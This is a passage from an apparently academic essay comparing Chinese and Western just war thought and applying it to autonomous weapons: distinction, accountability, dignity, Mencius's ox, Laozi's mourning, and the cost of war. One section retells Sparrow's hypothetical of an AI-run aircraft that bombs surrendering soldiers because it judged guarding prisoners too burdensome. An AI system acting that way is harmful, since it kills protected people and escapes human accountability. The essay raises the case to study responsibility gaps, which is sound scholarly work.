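| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just cause | Defence of an innocent state; punishment of tyrants and aggressors (Daoists accept only defence) | Defence; older writers add punishment of wrongs | Reasons, with older Western writers; verdicts on conquest, with modern ones |
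| Rightful authority | A superior, a truly virtuous king or Heaven; equals may not punish each other | A sovereign who has no superior | Words |
| Right intention | Relief for the people, no plunder | Peace and the common good, no greed or cruelty | Verdicts |
| Last resort | Weapons are ill-omened, and a ruler uses them only when he has no choice | Most accept it, but they dispute its weight | Verdicts |
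| Prospects and cost | Mohists count everyone's losses, Sunzi his own side's | A good chance of success, and more good than harm for everyone | Reasons, with Mohists; verdicts, with Sunzi |
| Distinction | Spare the innocent; some writers exclude people who help a guilty ruler | Spare civilians, whatever they think of the war | Verdicts on children, the old and captives; none on a ruler's helpers |
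| Proportionality in attack | Limits on burning, felling and pursuit | Weigh expected civilian harm against military gain | Words |

### Causes, and the right to act on them

The two traditions sometimes make the same argument about just cause. Mozi's list of thefts, which begins with peaches and ends with the conquest of a state, closely resembles a passage in Augustine's *City of God* that Fraser points out. In it, Alexander the Great challenges a pirate to explain himself, and the pirate answers that they are in the same trade, but he is called a robber because he works on a small scale and Alexander is called an emperor because he works on a vast one. Augustine wrote more than eight hundred years after Mozi and could not have read him.

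Thinkers in both traditions also allowed wars that went beyond defence. In Mencius's account, Tang sent labourers to help the neighbouring state of Ge, a boy bringing them food was murdered there, and Tang attacked Ge to avenge him. Aquinas, who defined a just cause as the avenging of wrongs, could have accepted this war. According to Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, one school of modern readers holds that Aquinas allowed a ruler to strike first to thwart organised evildoing or protect innocent people. In a chapter of *Warfare Ethics in Comparative Perspective*, edited by Twiss, Lo and Chan, Ping-cheung Lo compares Mencius with Gratian, the twelfth-century compiler of church law, and finds similar ideas of just cause with different later histories.

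Daoists differ from all of these writers. Frettingham and Hwang report Ellen Zhang's reading of the *Daodejing*, in which its author distrusts the idea of righteousness because calling a war righteous means calling it good. That leaves self-defence as the only ground for war. The UN Charter is closer to this position than to Mencius or Aquinas.

Writers in both traditions hold that only a rightful authority may wage war, but they disagree on the most important question, whether a kingdom may make war on another independent kingdom ruled by a tyrant. Aquinas held that a private person may not make war because he can take his complaint to a superior, while a sovereign may because he has no superior. Mencius also starts from the fact that sovereigns have no superior, but concludes that one kingdom may not punish another unless Heaven appoints it to.

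Twiss and Chan (2012), in *The classical Confucian position on the legitimate use of military force*, nonetheless find in Mencius and Xunzi a criterion for who may wage war. They start from the Confucian contrast between a king who rules by virtue and a hegemon who rules by strength, and examine the disputed position of the lords-protector, powerful nobles who kept order while the Zhou kings were weak. On their reading, Confucians cared a great deal about who sends an army, as well as why.

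The two traditions differ on what qualifies a ruler to wage war. Kwon, in *A Confucian Contribution to the Catholic Just War Tradition*, argues that the Western criterion requires only that a leader hold office lawfully, while Confucians require him to have cultivated the virtues of a ruler. Kwon admits that this is too crude as a reading of Aquinas, for whom authority is legitimate only while it serves the common good. He still sees a gap, because on Aquinas's view a ruler who keeps a minimum of order may declare war without being a good man. The Confucian standard is more demanding but harder to apply. Outsiders can check whether a president was elected but not whether he is benevolent, and his own advisers are unlikely to tell him if he isn't.

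In a later chapter, *Classical Confucianism, punitive expeditions, and humanitarian intervention*, Twiss and Chan think the closest modern counterpart to the punitive expedition is the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states may step in when a government fails to shield its people from mass atrocities. The political theorist Sungmoon Kim objects that we cannot simply apply Mencius's idea of the expedition to a world of equal sovereign states.

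The objection is strong because Mencius assumed a single realm under one king. Liang, in *Chinese perspectives on the ad bellum/in bello relationship and a cultural critique*, quotes an ancient ode in which all land under heaven belongs to the king and everyone within the seas serves him. The lords of Mencius's day were in theory members of that realm, so a campaign against one of them resembled an arrest. Without the realm, either the campaign has no authority behind it or some state has taken the role of king for itself.

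A defender of Twiss and Chan can reply that the UN Security Council now fills the vacant post, and that this is why the responsibility to protect, as governments adopted it in 2005, requires action to go through the Council. The reply works for small states but not between China and the United States, because each can veto any resolution against itself and neither would accept the other as its superior. So although the traditions agree most deeply on punitive war, that agreement offers the two governments nothing they could use with each other, and either could use it to accuse the other.

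The two traditions agree on right intention. The Mohists praise the sage-king Yu for fighting the Miao without any thought of wealth or pleasure. In chapter 19 of the *Mozi*, they also address the subtler motive of a ruler who wants to conquer his neighbours to win a name for justice. They argue that he should instead give aid, keep his treaties and govern well, which would earn him that name more reliably. Western writers from Augustine onwards likewise rule out greed and cruelty and ask that a war aim at peace.

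Neither tradition offers a way to observe a ruler's intentions directly, but the Confucians had a test that could be applied after a war. According to Twiss and Chan, Mencius and Xunzi forbid annexation without the inhabitants' consent, and anyone can observe whether a ruler who came to rescue a people has since withdrawn. The modern list of ten criteria does not include this test. Western theorists have begun to discuss it only recently, in a third branch of just war theory that covers justice after war.

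### Whether a just war is still an evil

Lo's disagreement with James Turner Johnson, a leading American historian of just war thought, begins with the moral status of killing. In Johnson's account of the classic Western view, lethal force is morally neutral and becomes good or bad depending on who uses it, for what cause and with what intention. According to The National Interest's *The Broken Tradition*, early Christian writers considered restraint only after they had recognised a duty to use force. They based restraint on the same duty of love, which they extended even to the evildoer, and not on a presumption against doing harm.

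Johnson therefore holds that authority, cause and intention decide whether a war is right, while last resort and the chance of success are prudential checks that a statesman makes afterwards. According to First Things' *The Justice in Just War*, he calls it "a serious distortion" to put these checks at the centre.

Lo answers in *The art of war corpus and chinese just war ethics* (2012), which draws on the Seven Military Classics, imperial China's military canon from 1078, including Sunzi and the *Sima fa*. He finds that these books do not treat killing in war as neutral and that they make last resort a primary consideration. Liang gives similar evidence, listing six classical works that describe weapons as evil or ill-omened. Three of them belong to Lo's canon, and one is the *Han Feizi*, the work of a hard-line Legalist.

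The two sides would disagree about a case in which sanctions might free an occupied province in two years and an invasion would free it in two weeks. For Johnson, a lawful government with a just cause and a decent purpose already has the right to invade, and whether to wait is a question of good judgement. For a reader of Lo's texts, the deaths on both sides are an evil that needs an excuse, and the slowness of sanctions may not excuse them.

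One weakness in Lo's contrast between China and the West is that many Westerners reject Johnson's view. First Things' *Who Wants War?* names Johnson and the Catholic writer George Weigel among those who deny that just war theory contains a presumption against war. America's Catholic bishops disagree, and their position is closer to Laozi's than Johnson's is. According to Saint Mary's College of California's *The Paradox of a Just War*, the bishops hold that reasoning about going to war always begins with a case against it.

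The Chinese side is mixed too. Lü Buwei's scholars likened war to food and boats, which is close to Johnson's idea of a neutral tool, yet their compendium is also one of the six works on Liang's list.

Lo can fairly reply that he set out to compare the two classical traditions, and the evidence on those supports Johnson. Last resort is not among Aquinas's three conditions for a just war. Chinese writers probably gave it more weight than medieval Europeans did, and about as much as many Western Christians give it today. Governments in both countries say that they fight only when they must. They agree on the principle of last resort, but it rules out little until somebody specifies which alternatives a government has to try.

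The Mohists come closest to modern theorists in weighing the harm a war would do. Fraser notes that their principle of benefit to all should sometimes favour surrender, when a hopeless defence would bring worse reprisals than giving in. The modern requirement of probable success has the same consequence. In the *Mozi*, the spirits who order the sage-kings to attack also promise them victory, so even the portents include a forecast. Sunzi's calculations are harder to classify. Lo, in *Warfare ethics in Sunzi's Art of War*, reads the third chapter, where Sunzi prefers to take a state whole, as a moral position on both going to war and fighting it, and hopes that the Chinese army could build a full ethics of war on it. But the chapter's advice would suit a careful conqueror just as well, so it seems a weak basis for one.

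### Whom an army may harm

Lists of protected people and things appear throughout the Chinese texts, and a modern military lawyer would recognise nearly all of the protections. Liang cites two more lists besides those in the *Sima fa* and the *Xunzi*. The *Huainanzi*, a compendium from the second century BCE, forbids an army to enslave people, disturb graves or burn crops, and the *Six Secret Teachings*, one of the military classics, forbids it to kill captives or anyone who surrenders. Twiss and Chan find Confucian bans on attacking the defenceless, slaughtering enemy troops indiscriminately, abusing prisoners and destroying what civilians live on.

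The Chinese rules mostly depend on who is guilty. A punitive war targets a criminal, so the army should leave everybody else alone. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria reasoned in much the same way in the sixteenth century. He argued that the wicked caused the injury that justifies the war, so soldiers may not kill children, women, travellers or monks for it.

Modern law has replaced guilt with fighting as the test of who may be attacked. A conscript who hates the war may be innocent but is still a lawful target, while a propagandist who cheers on a tyrant from behind a desk is guilty but protected. Lü's scholars would have killed the propagandist because he aided the ruler. One scholar takes a passage on retreating soldiers in chapter 39 of the *Mozi* as a sign that the Mohists rejected humane rules of war altogether, but Fraser thinks it denies mercy only to wicked soldiers whom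 a punitive army is pursuing. Even on Fraser's reading, the passage conflicts with modern law, which protects a wicked soldier who surrenders as much as a good one. The *Sima fa* comes closest to modern law because, under its rules, soldiers treat grown men as enemies only if they fight.

Liang goes further and argues that the Chinese protected non-combatants on firmer grounds than Europeans did. The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel still classed an enemy nation's women and children as enemies, though ones who offer no resistance, and the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius asked soldiers to spare the harmless out of mercy if not justice. The comparison of doctrines is fair, but Liang concedes that China's history was no more peaceful than anyone else's, and mentions Qin's massacre of a reputed 400,000 prisoners in 260 BCE.

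Proportionality in attack is the weakest match in the table. Chinese writers limit how far an army may pursue and what it may burn. Neither Liang nor Fraser cites a passage in which a commander weighs the bystander deaths he expects against the military value of a target. If a just war leaves the innocent unharmed, as Mencius hoped, the commander has no such deaths to weigh. The modern rule exists because lawyers assume that some attacks on legitimate targets will kill civilians.

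### Why both armies need the same rules

The hardest difference to reconcile is over who has to obey the rules. Because Western lawyers separate *jus ad bellum* from *jus in bello*, the law of armed conflict binds aggressor and victim alike. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which China and the United States have both joined, apply "in all circumstances", and the preamble to the 1977 protocol rules out any distinction based on the causes for which the parties fight. The classical Chinese writers, by contrast, address the righteous army. They say a great deal about its duties to the people it comes to rescue but hardly anything about the duties of its enemy, whom they treat mostly as a criminal.

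This matters for limits on weapons. For example, a northern and a southern army could be fighting over a river province that both governments claim. Both have signed a treaty against drones that choose human targets without an operator. Jamming keeps bringing down the drones that need a link to an operator, and each army has a locked store of the banned kind.

If the treaty binds both armies whatever the cause of the war, an officer who wants to open the store of drones has to ask whether they choose their own targets. That can be hard to answer, as with the swarm and the scattered tanks, but it is a question about a machine, and officers on both sides can ask it in the same terms. If the treaty restricts only the aggressor, the officer has to ask who started the war. Each army already believes the other did, so both open their stores, and neither thinks it has broken the treaty.

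Rules that bind only the unjust side would fail even if a court decided which side that was. Suppose a court ruled against the north, so that the south could use autonomous drones and the north could not. Northern soldiers would die because their government kept a promise that gave them nothing in return, and the government, already branded a criminal, would gain little by keeping it. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Liang quotes, thought it impossible to picture a war in which one side obeyed rules that protected only the other. There is also a humanitarian reason for equal rules. A child in a northern town suffers as much from a drone strike as a child in a southern one, and neither started the war.

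### Older Europe, Walzer and McMahan

Liang is right that the separation of conduct from cause has a Western history, though a short one. For centuries Europeans tied conduct to cause as firmly as the Chinese did, and drew the harsher conclusion that a just cause loosened the rules. In 1139 a church council banned the use of crossbows, bows and siege machines, but only against Christians. In 1155 the troops of the emperor Frederick I killed more than a thousand citizens of Rome, and Pope Hadrian absolved the soldiers on the ground that they had fought the Church's enemies.

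Western thinkers came to separate the rules for fighting a war from the justice of its cause because they doubted who was in the right. Vitoria allowed that a war could be just on one side while the other fought in honest ignorance. He applied this to the peoples Spain was conquering in the Americas, who could not be blamed for failing to recognise Spain's supposed titles, and concluded that the Spanish should do them as little damage as possible. In the eighteenth century, Vattel held that the law of nations permits both sides in a war to do the same things. The paired terms *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello* became common only after the Austrian lawyer Josef Kunz used them in the 1930s.

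Western philosophers still disagree about whether the separation is morally true or merely useful. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revived the subject, thinks it is true. In his view, soldiers on both sides are moral equals because they did not choose the war and each threatens the other. Jeff McMahan and other revisionists deny this. McMahan argues that a soldier in an unjust war has no more right to kill people defending themselves against him than a bank robber has to shoot a guard who has drawn a gun. Lü's scholars made a similar point when they objected to defending tyrants.

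McMahan thinks the two sides are morally unequal, but he accepts equal legal rules for both because nearly every soldier believes his own side is right and no higher court can settle the question. His position shows that a person can believe wholeheartedly that some armies are righteous and others are not, and still sign a treaty that treats them alike.

Westerners have been tempted to loosen the rules of war for a good cause at least as much as the Chinese have. Walzer makes an exception to the rules for a "supreme emergency", and he thinks Britain's bombing of German cities was defensible while a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other way to strike back. Liang lists the American "war on terror" among the causes that some Westerners have used to justify going beyond the law of war.

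### Whether a righteous army binds itself

Liang's main argument is that the Chinese link between cause and conduct works in the opposite direction from the medieval European one. A just cause brings extra duties. An army shows that its cause is just by the way it fights, and cruelty puts the justice of the whole war in doubt. In 36 CE, Emperor Guangwu of the Han told his generals that they had lost the righteousness of the campaign after they burned and looted the surrendered city of Chengdu. In 1368, the founder of the Ming dynasty ordered his commanders to spare even the relatives of the Mongol royal house, and promised to punish disobedience without amnesty.

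In the river province, if officers on both banks believe that a righteous army does not use forbidden drones, both armies will keep their stores shut, because both claim to be righteous. The self-righteousness that wrecked the one-sided treaty now supports the limit. Since the duty does not depend on what the enemy does, it could also survive a breach by the other side, which a bargain might not.

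This is a serious argument with some support in present law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that force in self-defence must also comply with humanitarian law to be lawful. But the same opinion also gives some support to the opposing view, since the judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

The link seems likely to fail where a weapons limit depends on it most. An army that is losing a just war has to choose between restraint in its methods and its cause, and the duke of Song, who would not attack until his enemy had formed ranks, appears in the Chinese record mainly as a warning. In Liang's telling, no ruler in his episodes gives up a conquest because of how his men behaved; Guangwu, for example, reprimanded his generals but kept Chengdu.

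Tying conduct in war to the justice of the cause also gives no reason for restraint to an army that knows its cause is bad, or whose claim to a just cause nobody believes any longer. When the two are judged separately, that army's soldiers still have a reason for restraint, because shooting prisoners would make them criminals and fighting alone does not.

If a grave breach can make a just war unjust, a government whose drone has killed a column of refugees through a software fault cannot admit the fault without calling the whole war into question. It therefore has a strong reason to deny the incident or blame the enemy. If a war's conduct is judged separately from its cause, the government can admit the strike and still defend the war, which makes it easier for rivals to exchange information about accidents.

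Chinese diplomats have also tied the weapons used in a war to the justice of its cause. At the conference of 1974–77 that drafted the protocol to the Geneva Conventions, China's delegation argued that the kind of weapon an army used was "closely related to the type of war". It said that aggressors were likely to use cruel and genocidal weapons, while just wars were directed against such weapons. In 1979, during the negotiations that produced the CCW, China wanted to link the new treaty to the struggle of the world's peoples against aggression.

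Liang takes these statements as proof that the old link survives. They are, but they also show how easily the link can be reversed. A government that is sure its wars are just, and that just armies don't use cruel weapons, can conclude without examining its own weapons that they are not cruel.

Western delegations objected to this kind of language. Britain called talk of just and unjust wars in such a treaty "extremely dangerous", and the United States warned that it would lower the protection of war victims. Ronald Reagan later cited the protocol's special treatment of wars of national liberation as one reason for not ratifying it. China's position was milder than that of North Vietnam, whose delegates wanted the conference to condemn equality between just and unjust armies outright.

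Liang would also keep the separation. His proposal, which builds on the work of the legal scholar Frédéric Mégret, sets equal rules as a minimum and invites any government that claims a just cause to accept stricter ones. For autonomous weapons, that could mean a treaty limit that binds both armies in every war, plus a voluntary Chinese or American promise to keep a person in charge of strikes the treaty does not restrict. Rivals could not rely on the promise, but they would not need to, because the treaty would still bind both sides. China, as Liang notes, already accepts the separation in law, so its negotiators could sign the treaty without giving up the idea of a righteous war.

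## What each tradition implies about weapons that choose their own targets

Mozi and Vitoria lived long before weapons could choose their own targets, so applying their traditions to autonomous weapons means extending old principles to a new case. Listing the premises makes it easier to find where the extension fails.

Western philosophers have been writing about autonomous weapons for about twenty years. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the main objections as support for extrajudicial killing, the loss of human responsibility and a greater likelihood of war. Much less work starts from Chinese texts. Philip Ivanhoe has extended early Confucian ideas to weapons of mass destruction, and *Confucian Robotic Ethics* applies Confucian ethics to robots in general, including drones that strike or hold fire when they detect civilians. The arguments below, drawn from Mencius's sayings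 about weapons and oxen, from Laozi and from the Mohists, are reconstructions. They have not faced years of published criticism, and nobody knows whether officials in Beijing would find them persuasive.

### Telling a rifle from a hoe

The oldest objection to autonomous weapons is that they will kill the wrong people.

1. An attack is wrong unless the attacker tells civilians from fighters and judges that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.
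2. Machines cannot do either reliably.
3. So it is wrong to let a machine attack on its own.

Besides the rule about attacks, the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions and governments to review each new weapon before using it, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The claim about machines is true of only some tasks. Finding tanks in an empty desert is much easier for software than deciding whether a man is carrying a rifle or a hoe. Judging proportionality is harder still. A machine may be able to estimate how many people are in a building, but the building's military value depends on a commander's plans, which may have changed since the launch.

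Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served in Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her. A weapon programmed to follow the law might have, because the law may have counted her as a fighter. Killing her would have been terrible even if the machine had identified her correctly under the law. The *Sima fa*, which protects the young outright, gives a better answer here than modern law.

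Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines could spare more civilians than soldiers do. Devitt imagines a child walking into a building after a missile has been launched at it. A shell would hit the building anyway, but a smarter missile might notice the child and abort. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), some supporters argue that frightened and angry people cause civilian deaths, and that it may be wrong to restrict machines if they would kill fewer innocents. Filler partly agrees in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, arguing that a commander who refuses a more precise system in order to feel innocent is accepting harm he could have avoided.

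These are good reasons to put better sensors on weapons, but the missile that aborts is weak evidence for letting weapons attack alone. Its software calls off an attack that a person ordered, and an army could give software that power while still having a person approve every strike. The case for removing the person depends on situations where people are too slow or jamming has cut their link to the weapon, and a weapon that has lost its link also has less information. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target through its own cameras, a human operator and other intelligence. With only the cameras, it may not have enough evidence and have to withdraw. An enemy can also feed it false data. Filler adds that software trained in cities may classify ordinary behaviour in a village as hostile.

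### Who answers for the dead

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A court would try a human pilot for a war crime for doing this, and Sparrow asks whom it should try when the AI made the decision.

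1. A war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, because the machine learns and may do things that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine cannot, because it does not suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to send such machines to war.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by arguing that killing people when nobody answers for it treats them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who decided and why. The premise also has support outside philosophy. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, a paper for a US Army staff college symposium, lists responsibility with discrimination and proportionality among the criteria for conduct in war.

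Critics mostly attack what Sparrow says about programmers and commanders. He concedes that the autonomous weapons of his day resembled long-range artillery, where a commander accepts that some shells will go astray and is responsible when they do. He thinks this no longer holds once a machine acts on reasons of its own, and compares such machines to child soldiers. Children can act independently, so their commander does not fully control them, but they are too young to blame.

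The comparison can also support his critics. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of conscripting children and using them in combat. His guilt did not depend on what the children did there. A court could likewise convict a commander for releasing an unpredictable machine, whatever it did afterward.

Filler argues that an accountability gap appears only when institutions allow one. For example, a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin during a collision still loses her command. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) argues, against Sparrow, that programmers can be blamed for what the weapon does, because they control when and how it learns and can predict enough of its behavior.

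However, losing a command is much less serious than being convicted of murder, and criminal courts usually ask what the accused knew or intended. If a thoroughly tested machine did something nobody had ever seen it do, its commander might be guilty of very little. *Warfare* concedes that the gap argument is strongest for such unpredictable actions. Filler answers that armies may not use a system whose effects they cannot reasonably foresee. Sparrow would forbid that system too, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how predictable a given weapon is, which engineers can test.

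Sparrow also doubts that human approval solves the problem, because a pilot who fires at a shape that a computer has labelled hostile is relying on that label. Sparrow expects armies to stop requiring approval anyway, because battles are getting faster and links to operators are easy to attack.

The *Mencius* has a remark that sounds like a reply to Sparrow. When people were dying of hunger in his kingdom, King Hui of Liang blamed the harvest. In the translation in the Chinese Text Project's *Liang Hui Wang I*, Mencius asked him how this differed from stabbing a man and saying, "It was not I; it was the weapon" (1A3). He then got the king to agree that killing people with a stick, a sword or bad government comes to the same thing (1A4). Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument would run like this:

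1. Someone who kills with a tool answers for the death, whatever the tool.
2. A ruler also answers for deaths that his arrangements cause and that he could have prevented, even if he touches nobody.
3. An autonomous weapon is either a tool or an arrangement of this kind.
4. So the ruler who sends it out answers for the people it kills.

Sparrow looks for someone to blame among the people closest to the weapon, while Mencius blames the ruler. Mencius's approach would suit modern decisions well, because ministers and generals decide whether an army buys such weapons at all. But the parallel covers only deaths that a ruler could foresee, like the ones King Hui could have prevented by opening his granaries, and in those cases Sparrow's critics already have somebody to blame. Mencius also expected the penalty for making excuses to come from the people rather than a court. He promised the king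 that people would flock to him once he stopped blaming the year's harvest, which implied that they would stay away until then.

### Whether anyone has to see the victim

The argument from dignity does not depend on how well the machine performs.

1. Killing people is compatible with their dignity only if a human being has considered what it means to take their lives.
2. A machine cannot consider this.
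3. So killing by machine violates dignity, however few mistakes the machine makes.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued that an autonomous weapon reduces a person to data and that its victim has no one to appeal to for mercy. In Geneva, the Vatican's diplomats have pressed the ethical case against these weapons, and the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Ethical Reflections on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Augmented Soldiers* (2021) collects some of their statements.

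Better sensors cannot answer this argument, so its supporters may have to oppose autonomous weapons even if more people die as a result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also points out that people already leave life-and-death decisions to automated air defences, but these mostly destroy missiles and drones with nobody in them. Artillery is a greater difficulty for the argument, because a gunner does not consider the life of the particular person his shell will kill. Either shelling violates dignity too, or a general decision to attack is enough to respect it, in which case an officer who launches an autonomous weapon may have made such a decision. Sparrow takes the stricter view of mines and weapons of mass destruction, which he thinks are wrong partly because nobody decides which people they kill.

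Mencius tells a story about how seeing a victim affects the person who could kill it (1A7). King Xuan of Qi, who later annexed Yan, saw a man leading an ox to slaughter so that its blood could consecrate a bell. The king could not bear its frightened look and told the man to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was being stingy, but Mencius told him he had spared the ox because he had seen it and had not seen the sheep. One could base an argument about weapons that choose their own targets on this story.

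1. People hold back from killing when they see or hear the victim.
2. A weapon that finds and kills people out of everyone's sight removes this check.
3. So armies that have such weapons will kill more readily.
4. A benevolent ruler would not remove the check.

*Crimes of Dispassion* draws on Western sources and reaches a similar view of the danger. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, feared that systematic and dispassionate killing would produce more violence, and the paper takes up this fear.

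Seeing a victim does encourage restraint, but not reliably. The soldiers who killed elders in Yan could see them, and they served the king who had spared the ox. Distance does not always hide the victim either. Filler cites research on drone operators, who watch people for long periods in high definition and often suffer for it. The argument is therefore stronger against a weapon that nobody is watching through than against a drone with a remote pilot.

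The claim about the benevolent ruler has the least support in the text. Mencius did not scold the king for sparing an ox he had seen and sacrificing a sheep he had not. He called the substitution a technique of benevolence and added that a gentleman keeps away from the kitchen because he cannot bear to eat an animal whose cries he has heard. A general could follow that advice by not watching drone footage. Lee (2024), in *Temptation in Mengzi 1A7*, notes that "technique of benevolence" may only describe how benevolence works, not recommend anything.

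Mencius wanted the king to extend to his people, most of whom he never saw, the kindness he had shown an ox he had seen. Kim (2022), in *Moral Extension and Emotional Cultivation in Mèngzǐ*, finds that this advice could mean either acting on compassion at once or cultivating it over a long time. A ruler who had fully cultivated compassion would not need to see people to feel it for them. Few lieutenants have reached that point, so the passage gives an army a fair reason to have a person watch whom a weapon targets, though Mencius does not say that killing people unseen is always wrong.

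### From flooded fields to nuclear weapons

Ivanhoe (2012), in *"Heaven's Mandate" and the Concept of War in Early Confucianism*, offers a model for applying old texts to new weapons. He argues that benevolence and early Confucian ideas about war and the state justify rejecting any use of weapons of mass destruction. With the steps filled in from the *Mencius*, the argument goes as follows.

1. A state exists for the sake of its people.
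2. A good ruler fights only to protect people from harm, and the enemy's subjects are among those people.
3. Weapons of mass destruction kill them indiscriminately.
4. So no purpose that could justify a war could justify using these weapons.

The *Mencius* supports the claim about the state with the story of King Tai, an ancestor of the Zhou kings (1B15). When northern tribes wanted his land, he left it to them because he would not let people die for the land that was supposed to feed them. Leaving suited a small people with somewhere else to go. A modern state that faced conquest and could not defend itself without nuclear weapons would find it much harder to accept, and governments want those weapons most in that situation.

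Ivanhoe says that Confucianism was only one of many Chinese schools, and he takes up Julia Ching's observation that Chinese armies flooded land and killed non-combatants in huge numbers. His argument gives a Confucian a good reason to reject weapons that choose their own targets, but it is not evidence that Chinese generals have thought this way.

Ivanhoe's point about indiscriminate killing does not carry over to autonomous weapons, because they might be able to spare a child who lives near a barracks, which a hydrogen bomb cannot do. Ivanhoe's method supports at most a rule against weapons that cannot tell civilians from combatants, and that rule, like the Western objection, would lapse once they could. The Confucian version remains stricter in one respect. Western lawyers accept some civilian deaths as a side effect if the target is valuable enough, but in a war to rescue the people of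 Yan, each of those deaths would also count against the reason for fighting.

### Mourning the dead and defending walls

Laozi's demand that the victor weep for the dead suggests a different test.

1. A victor must mourn the people his army has killed.
2. Nobody can mourn deaths that nobody knows about.
3. So an army should not use a weapon that kills people without anyone finding out.

The duty requires somebody to find out roughly how many people died and who they were. It cannot require much more detail, since no ancient general knew the name of everyone his men had killed. Filler notes that AI systems can keep fuller records than soldiers do, but that a person must still answer for what those records contain. Laozi's test thus supports requiring autonomous weapons to record their strikes and officers to review the dead, a rule a cautious army might adopt anyway. Filler also draws on Walzer's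 idea that leaders who do harm for good reasons carry a moral burden they cannot escape. An American officer who accepts this could agree with Laozi about the funeral.

The Mohists judged a device by what people used it for. Their argument, extended to autonomous weapons, would favour some of them.

1. It is right to defend an innocent state and wrong to conquer one.
2. Devices that help people do right are good work.
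3. So autonomous weapons that defend innocent states are good work, and those that serve conquest are not.

Few weapons serve only attack or only defence. A gun that protects a port also protects an invasion fleet gathering there, and a small state might defend itself by sending long-range drones against that fleet. The Mohists dealt with this by choosing whom to help, and Philosophy Now's *Mohist Anti Militarism and Just War Theory* notes that they helped only smaller states under threat. Neither the United States nor China would accept being denied weapons on that basis, so a treaty cannot use the test in that form. It could favour weapons that are hard to use for conquest, such as short-range guns that stay where they are.

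### When war becomes cheap

The most practical Chinese argument for restraint is that war ruins those who wage it. Sunzi and the Mohists both supported it with figures. Mencius made it to King Xuan of Qi in the conversation about the ox. He guessed that the king wanted to rule all the other states. Since Qi was only one of nine regions of about the same size, Mencius said, trying to do this by war was like climbing a tree to look for fish. He said it was worse, because a man who looks for fish in a tree suffers no disaster afterwards, while a king who tries to conquer the other states does.

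1. Rulers avoid wars that they expect to cost them more than they gain.
2. War costs a ruler soldiers, money and the goodwill of other states.
3. So a ruler who understands his own interests will start few wars.

This argument can influence a ruler who has no interest in justice, and it doesn't depend on courts or on trust between rivals. It also works in elected governments because, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the deaths of soldiers create a political barrier to war.

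The main objection is that autonomous weapons may reduce the lives and money a state loses by going to war. Sparrow says armed forces want uncrewed aircraft because they save the lives of their own side, whose loss is politically unacceptable, and because they should cost less than aircraft with pilots. A ruler who holds back only to avoid such losses will hold back less as his machines improve, which is when other states most need him to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start a conflict when they can rely on autonomous systems. Filler thinks software that predicts an enemy's attack adds to the danger, because a leader may treat a pre-emptive strike as a way of managing risk. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, also finds that autonomous weapons conflict with the principles for going to war, which is a separate question from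 whether their programming can follow the rules of fighting.

Taken alone, the objection that these weapons make politicians less cautious by reducing their own side's losses would also apply to body armour and field hospitals, which nobody would take away from soldiers. Reducing the risk to soldiers can also make it easier to use force for good causes. After eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, Washington was unwilling to send troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda the following year.

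Autonomous weapons also weaken only some of the reasons to avoid war. Mencius asked King Xuan why he endangered his soldiers and stirred up the resentment of other lords, and a robot army would remove only the danger to soldiers. China and the United States could wreck each other's ports, factories and trade without losing many troops, and both have nuclear weapons, so they should still be wary of a full war with each other. The objection that autonomous weapons make war easier to start applies more to attacks on weak states and to small clashes at sea, where a leader may think he is risking only a few machines.

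The Mohists can answer the objection because they also count enemy deaths, which an uncrewed army does not reduce. But this turns their prudential argument back into a moral one, which will not persuade a ruler who doesn't care how many foreigners die.

### A harbour and a swarm

Suppose a navy guards a base with automatic guns. Signs and radio messages warn boats to stay out of a marked zone. During an alert, an officer switches the guns on, and they fire on any boat that enters the zone and keeps coming. She watches the radar and can switch the guns off. Navies have a good military reason to want such a system. In 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat killed seventeen sailors aboard the destroyer USS *Cole* in the port of Aden.

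Suppose also that an army launches two hundred drones at a district three hundred kilometres away. The drones search it for twelve hours without communicating with anyone, and attack men whose age, movements and companions match a profile of enemy fighters.

Both systems are autonomous weapons. Some weapons already in service also qualify under the definition that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the Geneva Conventions, gave the CCW in 2016. The table applies each argument to both cases.

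| Test | Harbour guns | Swarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction | Pass if civilian boats get clear warnings | Fails while farmers can match the profile |
| Responsibility | The officer can foresee and stop the firing | The officer knows that some victims will be innocent, and cannot stop it |
| Dignity | Fail if the boats have crews | Fails |
| Confucian purpose of war | Pass as defence | Fails, because it kills people a just war should protect |
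| King Xuan's ox | Someone is watching, though only on radar | Nobody is watching |
| Laozi's mourning | The defenders can find the dead | Nobody may know who died |
| Mohist defence | Pass unless the base serves an aggressor | Fails in a conquest, but not clearly against an invading army |
| Cost of war | Raise it for the attacker | Lowers it for the attacker |

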